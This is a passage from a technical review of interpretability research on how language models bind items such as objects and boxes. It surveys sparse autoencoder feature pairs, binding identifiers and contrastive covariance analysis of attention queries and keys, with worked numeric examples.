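Here $f_i$ represents a filler such as "actor", $r_i$ represents a role such as "subject", and $\mathrm{vec}$ lays out the matrix as one long vector. After fitting this model, Zhang and McCoy used a formula to build SAEs with one feature for each combination, such as "the subject is an actor". They tested these SAEs on sentences like "the actor will see the chef" in six language and embedding models. The constructed SAEs explained 96% of the variance in the activations on average, compared with about 98% for trained ones.

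This result alone doesn't show that the models build their representations from fillers and roles. A list of unrelated features, one for each combination, could do equally well. In an exploratory experiment, Zhang and McCoy left some combinations out of training, and the fitted model still generalised to them. This is better evidence, because a list of unrelated features couldn't do that. But Zhang and McCoy specified the fillers and roles by hand, which is much easier for a fixed sentence pattern than for ordinary text.

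Another reply is to change the dictionary. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, add products of active features to an SAE's decoder. Leaving out the products of three features, the reconstruction is

$$\hat x = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} f_i f_j\, d_{ij}$$

The features "star" and "coffee" can together produce a direction for "Starbucks" that neither has alone. All the $d_{ij}$ share a small set of directions to keep the number of weights manageable. Across four language models, classifiers trained on the features improved by about 8% on average, with similar reconstruction error.

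The interaction weights barely correlated with how often two features occur together (0.06), whereas the covariance of ordinary SAE features correlated strongly with it (0.82). So the products seem to represent more than frequent co-occurrence.

Products would help with the box text only at some tokens. If the activation at Z contains "jam" and "label Z", their product represents the right combination. But if the activation at the last token contains the hat, the jam and both labels at equal strength, the products for all four combinations are present in both texts. A product is also the same in either order, so it can't show which feature fills which role unless the features already do.

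Attention may offer a more direct way to find the hidden structure. If an earlier head copies objects to labels, the "paired with jam" feature should point roughly along $W_{OV}\, v_{jam}$, and "paired with hat" along $W_{OV}\, v_{hat}$. Wattenberg and Viégas call such transformed copies *echo features*. They suggest looking for a single matrix that maps many features to their echoes, and the earlier head's $W_{OV}$ is a candidate. If it worked for many objects, a researcher could replace a long list of "paired with" features with one rule.

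A feature pair wouldn't reveal a role if the link between two items had no readable content. Feng and Steinhardt's binding vectors mark two items as belonging together by being similar. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that these vectors could be effectively random in each text, as long as different groups get different ones. An SAE might then learn no features for them. A head could still compare the vectors through $W_{QK}$, but nobody could name the features that matched.

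### Another dictionary, another list of pairs

Two dictionaries can decompose the same scores into different pairs, even when every feature is readable. Only two directions of the keys matter in the example, so we can write the key of O as (1, 0), the key of Z as (1, 1) and the query as (2, 3), which gives scores of 2 and 5 as before. Dictionary A has the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and dictionary B has (1, 0) and (1, 1).

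| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Active at O | "box label" | "label of another box" |
| Active at Z | "box label" and "paired with jam" | "label of the jam's box" |
| Parts of Z's score | 2 + 3 | 5 |
| Average number of active features | 1.5 | 1 |
| Attention to Z after removing its jam feature | 50% | 12% |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the keys exactly. B needs fewer active features, so SAE training would tend to produce it, although the rule is easier to see in A. The effect of removing a feature also depends on the dictionary. In A, the removal leaves the labels with equal attention, while in B it takes away everything that made Z look like a box label, and most of the attention moves to O.

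Real dictionaries differ a good deal. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. With 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, the SAEs shared only 30% of their features. If the two halves of a feature pair recurred independently at that rate, only 9% of pairs would appear in both dictionaries. This is a rough illustration, since attention inputs may behave differently and an unmatched feature may have a similar one in the other dictionary. Paulo and Belrose also found that the basic ReLU design was more stable than one that keeps a fixed number of features active.

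The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. A feature in a small SAE often splits into several narrower ones in a larger SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) also trains SAEs on the decoder directions of other SAEs and breaks them down further. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, therefore treats dictionary width as a training choice rather than a count of the model's features.

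Methods that don't use SAEs still involve a choice of decomposition. Lee and colleagues divide queries into subspaces for different kinds of information. Where two subspaces overlap, the shared part counts towards whichever one they project out first. The pairs of weight components in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also come from a trained decomposition.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. Researchers can still make claims about feature pairs if they base them on results that hold across several dictionaries. In the example, Z leads O by 3 in both dictionaries, and in both the lead comes from a feature that depends on the jam. Exchanging the boxes moves the lead to O. It is therefore much safer to claim that this head favours the label linked to the jam than to claim that it uses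 two particular pairs.

### Telling a role from its correlates

A pair could appear in every dictionary and still be mislabeled. In the two box texts, a feature for "paired with jam" would be active on exactly the same tokens as a feature for "second label". *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* notes that when each object has one box, the order of the items and the links between them are interchangeable. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separate such explanations by constructing pairs of texts for which each explanation predicts a different answer.

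*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) proposes a way to measure binding information separately from information about which features are present. In the box text, a list of the hat, the jam, O and Z leaves two possible pairings, so one bit of information is missing if they are equally likely. Nine objects and nine boxes have 362,880 possible pairings, or about 18.5 bits. A reliable "paired with jam" feature supplies some of this information, unlike "box label". However, finding the information in an activation with a probe doesn't show that an attention head uses it.

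Changing a feature and seeing how the answer changes is a stronger test, but it can also mislead. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) studied who does what to whom in sentences, such as whether a doctor treats a nurse or the reverse. In three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, they examined a small part of the residual stream that researchers can translate into words. Simple classifiers could identify the roles almost perfectly from the full residual stream, but they did worse on this small part than on a random part of the same size.

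Dawlah and colleagues then pushed the activations along directions fitted to the roles. In two of the three models, this changed which person the model named as the one acting. But the effect on binding, which they measured by comparing two sentences with opposite roles, was no larger than that of control directions. Suppose the log-odds of answering "doctor" are 4 when the doctor treats the nurse and −4 when the nurse treats the doctor. If a push raises them to 6 and −2, "doctor" becomes more likely in both cases, but the gap between the sentences is still 8, so the push hasn't changed the model's information about who treated whom.

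Echo features can cause the opposite mistake. A researcher might take the "jam" direction from the token "jam", add it at O, and find that attention doesn't change. The later head may respond to $W_{OV}\, v_{jam}$ but not to $v_{jam}$. Both directions can be used to predict that jam is involved, but only $W_{OV}\, v_{jam}$ would affect this head's attention. Wattenberg and Viégas call such a mismatch a *predict/control discrepancy*. The failed intervention wouldn't show that the head doesn't use the link.

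For the box text, a good test would change the feature and the question separately. In the first text, the researcher could strengthen "paired with jam" at Z and ask about the hat. If the feature affects attention only through its match with "question about the jam", attention should stay on O. If attention moves to Z, the feature attracts attention whatever the question is about, and "paired with jam" is a wrong or at least incomplete label.

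## 2025–2026: Experiments on binding in query-key space

In most experiments on how models link items, such as jam and the box it is in, researchers compared many texts, averaged out everything except the link, and then changed what was left, rather than starting from SAE features. Early experiments did this on whole activations. In February 2026, Lee and colleagues applied the idea to the queries and keys of single attention heads.

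### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt, who reversed a model's answers about Alice and Bob by swapping two vectors, explain the result with *binding identifiers*. On their account, the model gives each pair in the text an abstract tag and adds a vector for this tag to the activations of both items:

$$x_{person} = f(person) + b_E(k), \qquad x_{country} = g(country) + b_A(k)$$

Here $k$ is the number of the pair. The model answers a question about a person by looking up the country with the matching tag.

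If this account is right, replacing the activation at a country with one from the same place in another text should make the model pair the person with the new country, because the tag is the same. The model did this. The tag should also still work if we move the activations. Feng and Steinhardt shifted the positions used in the rotary encoding until the two people had traded places, and the answers hardly changed. The model therefore doesn't look up the answer by a token's current position, though the tag may still record which pair came first when the model read the text.

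The tags also transfer between tasks. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt removed the tags and added ones they had estimated on other tasks:

| Source of the tags | Accuracy on people and countries |
|---|---|
| The same task | 0.88 |
| A version that lists all the people before any country | 0.87 |
| Fruits | 0.80 |
| Colored shapes | 0.71 |
| Biographies | 0.47 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |

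Chance is 0.33. The second row's result is especially useful because a model can't link a person to a country in that version just because they are next to each other. But the mechanism was different in one question-answering task, and the interventions worked better in larger models.

Mixtures of tag vectors often worked as tags too. If the tags of two pairs were close together, accuracy fell towards 50%, while distant tags worked reliably. Feng and Steinhardt speculated that some attention heads compare tags through their query and key weights, which would explain why distance matters, but they didn't identify such heads.

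### Retrieval by order, identity and pointer

Later studies concluded that the tag is mainly the pair's place in the order. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) credits *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* with finding a low-dimensional subspace for this order and showing that changes within it make the model pair different items. Order explained the answers well in texts with two or three pairs, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether it still does with 20 pairs.

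Their method copies the activation at the last token from one text into another, and they chose the texts so that each explanation predicts a different answer. The first text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. If we copy the activation from the second text into the first, the possible answers are:

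| What the model uses to find the answer | Value in the second text | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The second group | jam |
| Identity of the queried item | Ann | ale |
| Direct pointer to the answer | "pie" | pie |

If the copied activation had no effect, the model would still answer "tea". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the three mechanisms positional, lexical and reflexive.

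In Gemma 2 2B, order determined the answer when it indicated a group near the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others came from groups close to the one it indicated. Identity and the pointer mattered more there. Identity contributed most when the answer was the last item in its group, and the pointer contributed most when the answer was the first, because the first item's token can't have received information about the items after it. The pattern was similar in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

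If the copied activation contains a pointer, the model should give the second text's answer, but it would also do so if the activation already contained that answer. To distinguish these explanations, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used second texts whose answer, such as "cod", didn't occur in the first. The model didn't say "cod" when they copied the activation just before the model looks up the answer, but it did when they copied the activation one layer later. The earlier activation therefore contained something that the model still had to look up in the text.

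They then fitted a simple formula for the score $Y_i$ of each group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{pos}\, \mathcal N\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{lex}[i_L]\, \mathbf 1\{i = i_L\} + w_{ref}[i_R]\, \mathbf 1\{i = i_R\}$$

The order term is a bell curve centered on $i_P$, the group indicated by order, and is wider when $i_P$ is in the middle of the list. The other two terms each raise the score of one group, $i_L$ for identity and $i_R$ for the pointer. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the formula's predictions averaged 0.95. Always predicting $i_P$ scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 for treating all groups alike.

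That comparison understates the importance of order, because predicting a single group is heavily penalised whenever the model picks a neighboring one. The bell curve alone, without identity or the pointer, reached 0.69 to 0.84 depending on which item in the group was the answer, so order is still a large part of the explanation, though an imprecise one. When the researchers put filler sentences between the groups, identity became less important and order even less precise.

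For the box text, only identity uses the jam itself to find the label. Order also leads to the right label if the model first identifies the jam as part of the second pair. The experiments show that both kinds of information are present at the last token. But because they replace the whole activation, they can't show which part of a head's query matches which part of a key.

### Contrastive covariance

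Lee and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, look for that match directly. Their method, *contrastive covariance*, needs no SAE and no training. The researcher chooses a variable, such as which object is in a box, and collects three vectors from many texts:

- a query $q$, which calls for a certain value of the variable
- a key $k_+$ from a source token that has this value
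- a key $k_-$ from a source token that has a different value but is otherwise comparable

The product $q k^\top$ is a table with every entry of the query multiplied by every entry of the key. The method averages these tables for matching and mismatching keys and subtracts:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb E\big[q\,k_+^\top\big] - \mathbb E\big[q\,k_-^\top\big]$$

To see why this isolates the variable, suppose that queries and keys depend on two independent variables, $z_1$ and $z_2$, which are vectors that average to zero. Write $z_1'$ and $z_2'$ for their values at the source token:

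$$q = Q_1 z_1 + Q_2 z_2, \qquad k = K_1 z_1' + K_2 z_2'$$

The matrices $Q_1$ and $K_1$ place the first variable in the query and the key. Multiplying out $q k^\top$ gives four terms. The two that mix the variables average to zero because the variables are independent. The term for $z_2$ is the same in both averages, because $k_+$ and $k_-$ have the same value of $z_2'$, so it cancels. What remains depends only on the first variable:

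$$\Delta C = Q_1 \Big( \mathbb E\big[z_1 z_1^\top\big] - \mathbb E\big[z_1 z_1'^\top \mid z_1' \neq z_1\big] \Big) K_1^\top$$

In a small example, both variables are either 1 or −1, with $q = (z_1, z_2)$ and $k = (3z_1', 2z_2')$. The average table has 3 in its top left corner when $z_1$ matches and −3 when it doesn't. The other entries don't change, so the difference between the two tables is 6 in that corner and zero elsewhere. This difference has rank one and points along the first axis on both the query and key sides.

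A singular value decomposition then gives the directions:

$$\Delta C = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

The vectors $u_k$ span the part of query space that contains the variable, and the vectors $v_k$ span the corresponding part of key space. Lee and colleagues set the rank to the number of singular values needed to cover 99% of the sum of their squares. Franco and Crovella applied the same decomposition to a head's weights. Here the matrix comes from a comparison between texts, so we know in advance what its directions should represent.

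The diagonal entries of $\Delta C$ add up to the average amount by which a match raises the score, which is 6 in the example. Each singular piece contributes $\sigma_k\, u_k^\top v_k$ to this sum, which is zero if $u_k$ and $v_k$ are orthogonal, however large $\sigma_k$ is. The method can therefore find directions that vary together in queries and keys without affecting the average score, so researchers need interventions to check whether a subspace matters.

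### A toy task and its failure case

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on a task where they knew the right answer. They trained a single attention head to search 16 vectors, each made from the values of two variables and one of ten labels. A final vector gave the two values of one of the 16, and the head had to find the matching vector and return its label. Each variable was a list of 2 to 12 entries, which were signs in the first version of the task and continuous numbers in the second. The head had 8 or 16 dimensions.

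When both variables fitted into the head, the method recovered the right ranks. One variable with three signs has eight possible values, and these appeared as the corners of a cube in the recovered subspace, with queries and keys at the same corners. The researchers then exchanged parts of the keys of two source tokens. With $P$ as the projection onto the recovered key subspace, the new key of token A is

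$$\tilde k_A = k_A + P\,(k_B - k_A)$$

and likewise for B. Exchanging the parts for both variables moved all the attention from one token to the other. Random subspaces of the same size usually had much less effect. The exception was when the two variables together had nearly as many dimensions as the head, because then even a random exchange replaces almost the whole key.

The method failed when the two variables needed more dimensions than the head had. The head compressed both into fewer dimensions, the recovered ranks were too low, and entries of one variable interacted with entries of the other. In such a head, a subspace recovered for one variable could also contain part of the other, so exchanging it would change both. Lee and colleagues leave open how often this happens in real models.

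Even when there was enough room, it was unclear what counted as one feature, because the entries of each variable were independent and the head handled them separately. A recovered rank of three could mean one three-dimensional feature or three unrelated features that the researcher had grouped together.

### Categories in Llama

Lee and colleagues then studied Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, starting with *filter heads*, which attend to the items in a list that belong to the category in the question, such as fruits. They used 2,000 prompts to select the three heads whose attention most favoured the right items. For each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries), they compared the keys of items in the category with the keys of items outside it.

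Each category gave a $\Delta C$ of rank one. This is weaker evidence for one-dimensional categories than it seems. If every question is about fruits and the queries don't depend on which particular items are in the list, both averages contain nearly the same mean query $\bar q$. The difference is then about

$$\Delta C \approx \bar q\,\big(\bar k_+ - \bar k_-\big)^\top$$

which has rank one however complicated the category is.

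In the interventions, swapping key components in the subspace spanned by the five directions moved much more attention from items in one category to items in another than swapping them in a random five-dimensional subspace did. It didn't move all the attention, so these heads probably also use something else.

### Order and identity in the box text

The box prompts are longer versions of our text, with nine objects in nine boxes and a question about one of them. The query comes from the last token and the keys from the box labels. Lee and colleagues found nine heads that attended to the correct label at least 30% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

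They ran one comparison for order and another for identity:

| | Order | Identity |
|---|---|---|
| Matching key | Label whose place in the list matches the queried object | Label of the jam's box when the question is about the jam |
| Mismatching key | Labels at other places | The same label in a copy of the text with a pen instead of the jam |
| Rank | Usually 2 or 3 | Usually 9 or 10 |

The comparison for identity is especially clean because only the object changes, while the label and its place in the list stay the same. If the keys at "Z" differ in a way that matches the question, the activation at "Z" must contain information about which object is in the box. We had to assume this information for the invented "paired with jam" feature.

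The comparison for order is harder to interpret, because the label with the matching place is also the label of the jam's box. Lee and colleagues reduced this problem by asking about one object while estimating the subspace and about other objects when testing it. With the object fixed, the part of the query that represents it is constant, so identity can add at most a rank-one term to $\Delta C$. One of the two or three dimensions could still come from that term, but a direction that only separates the jam from other objects shouldn't help much when the question is about something else.

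Nine places could have taken up about eight dimensions, so a rank of two or three suggests they share directions. The ranks also levelled off as the researchers used more objects, so the identity subspace seems to give each object its own combination of about ten numbers rather than a separate direction.

In 1,000 test prompts, Lee and colleagues swapped key components between the right label and another label. Swapping them in either subspace moved some of the attention, swapping them in both moved most of it, and swapping them in random subspaces of the same rank had almost no effect. The two subspaces together take up only 11 to 13 of the head's 128 dimensions. The researchers ran the same kinds of interventions on Qwen 3-4B Instruct but don't report the subspaces' ranks for that model.

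We would expect a partial effect from each subspace if the head uses both to select the same label. Suppose that order and identity each add 2 to Z's score and nothing to O's, and everything else adds 1 to both:

| Exchanged key components | Score of Z | Score of O | Attention to Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 | 1 | 98% |
| Order | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 | 50% |
| Identity | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 | 50% |
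| Both | 1 | 5 | 2% |

These experiments are the most direct evidence so far that attention scores depend on which object is in which box. They measure where the heads attend, but not whether the model's answer changes. They also don't trace which earlier heads put the information at each label.

### Splitting a score into order, identity and the rest

The same subspaces can divide up an individual score. Lee and colleagues project the query onto the order subspace, project what is left onto the identity subspace, and keep the remainder:

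$$q = q_{order} + q_{identity} + q_{rest}, \qquad s = q_{order}^\top k + q_{identity}^\top k + q_{rest}^\top k$$

Each source token's score is then the sum of three numbers. In the example shown, the head relied more on identity than on order, though the identity subspace also has more dimensions and so more room to pick up other information. Order also favoured one wrong box, and identity favoured another. These errors would be easy to miss in the attention pattern, because the softmax can make small contributions almost invisible.

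A third part of the scores remained unexplained. As with the "box label" pair, this part affects the choice of Z only if it differs between the labels. We should also be careful comparing this split with the interventions, because the split uses the query-side subspaces while the interventions use the key-side ones. If the two sides don't line up exactly, $q_{order}^\top k$ can include parts of the key unrelated to order.

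### Variables that need several dimensions

A variable such as order may need more than one dimension because of how dot products work. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied a clearer case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict where each line ends in a text with lines of fixed width, the model must compare the number of characters in the current line, $i$, with the line width, $w$, which it gets from earlier lines.

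If the query contained only $i$ and the key only $w$, their product would be proportional to $i \cdot w$. After 38 characters, the score would be 1,520 for a line width of 40 and 3,040 for a line width of 80. The head would attend more with the wider line, although the end of that line is much further away. No choice of weights can fix this in one dimension, because the weights only multiply the result by a constant.

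Two dimensions are enough for a comparison. Represent each number by an angle, $\theta_i$ or $\theta_w$, that grows with it, and let the head's weights rotate one angle by a fixed amount $\varphi$:

$$s = \cos\big(\theta_w - \theta_i - \varphi\big)$$

If the angles grow evenly, the score depends on the difference between width and count, and it is highest when a certain number of characters remain. Writing this score as feature pairs takes two rank-one terms, one for the cosines and one for the sines, and both are usually active at once. This may be one reason rank-one pairs reproduced attention patterns poorly.

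Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in Haiku, but with more dimensions. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between these averages, which lay along a twisted curve. The extra dimensions let the model keep neighbouring counts apart without making the vectors for large counts very long. Replacing the count within these six dimensions changed where the model broke the line.

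Certain heads then rotate the curve for the count so that it lines up with the curve for the width, with a small offset. In the residual stream, the directions for the two quantities had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Applying the head's query and key weights brought the similarity close to 1 for widths slightly larger than the count. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such structure. The model uses several of these heads with different offsets because a single head can't distinguish, for example, 5 remaining characters from 17.

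Gurnee and colleagues got their first clue from feature pairs, the strongest of which matched "the current count is 35 to 50" with "the previous line was 40 to 60 characters long". Ten features covered the whole range of counts, with two or three active at a time. The rotation describes the whole comparison with one rule instead of a list of such pairs. But they could find this rule only because they knew which quantities to look for, and they warn that the approach takes a lot of work and may not extend to less obvious variables.

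The order of boxes may work similarly. If the keys for nine places share two or three dimensions, neighbouring places probably have similar keys, so a query for the fifth box would also score fairly high with the fourth and sixth. This fits the neighbouring answers that Gur-Arieh and colleagues observed, but nobody has shown that the order subspace causes them.

Order can also have more than one coordinate. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts in which each person has several properties, such as a birthplace and a current home. They trained a linear model to predict, from the activation at each city, the index of the person it belongs to and the index of its relation to that person. Two to five dimensions of a middle layer in Llama 3 8B were enough to predict both, and the cities formed a grid with people along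 one axis and relations along the other.

Dai and colleagues tested whether the model uses this grid by moving a city's activation to many points on it. The model scored the city highest when its activation was in the cell that the question asked about, and lower further away. Disturbing the activations along the grid reduced accuracy, while disturbing them in random directions had little or no effect. This role binding is richer than in the box text, because the model has to link "Berlin" both to Jose and to living somewhere. The experiments were on activations, so they don't show which heads read the grid through their queries and keys.

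### Finding binding without naming it first

All of these methods require researchers to label what they are looking for in advance. Lee and colleagues have to sort keys into matches and mismatches, and Dai and colleagues have to number every person and relation. Two other studies from 2026 also begin with labels. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) averages activations separately for questions about the first and the second pair, then adds the difference to the activations for questions about new items. Oh and Demberg average the queries and keys of selected heads for each binding identifier, then shift either the queries or the keys to test whether attention changes accordingly.

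Unlike an SAE, contrastive covariance finds one dense subspace for one chosen variable. It can confirm that a head uses the object's identity, but it can't reveal a variable that nobody thought to test. Its subspaces for different variables can also overlap, and together they don't fully describe the head.

Published attention examples from methods that need no labels cover topics other than binding. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* learns its query and key pieces without labels, and its three case studies cover attention to the previous token, movement of information between syntactic boundaries, and constructions such as "it is". In the last one, a query piece that is active on certain forms of "to be" interacts with two key pieces, which seem to have largely the same function. Yan and colleagues examined only one case in detail, a switch for the first token. *Singular Vectors of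 Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) studies the indirect object task, in which the answer stays the same when the names swap positions.

Lee and colleagues name unsupervised decomposition as a natural next step and expect two difficulties. The method would have to handle variables of different ranks, such as a two-dimensional order subspace and a ten-dimensional identity subspace. It would also find components that appear to do the same thing, as order and identity do in an ordinary box text. A researcher would need texts in which the two give different results to tell them apart, and would have to suspect what the components represent before writing those texts.
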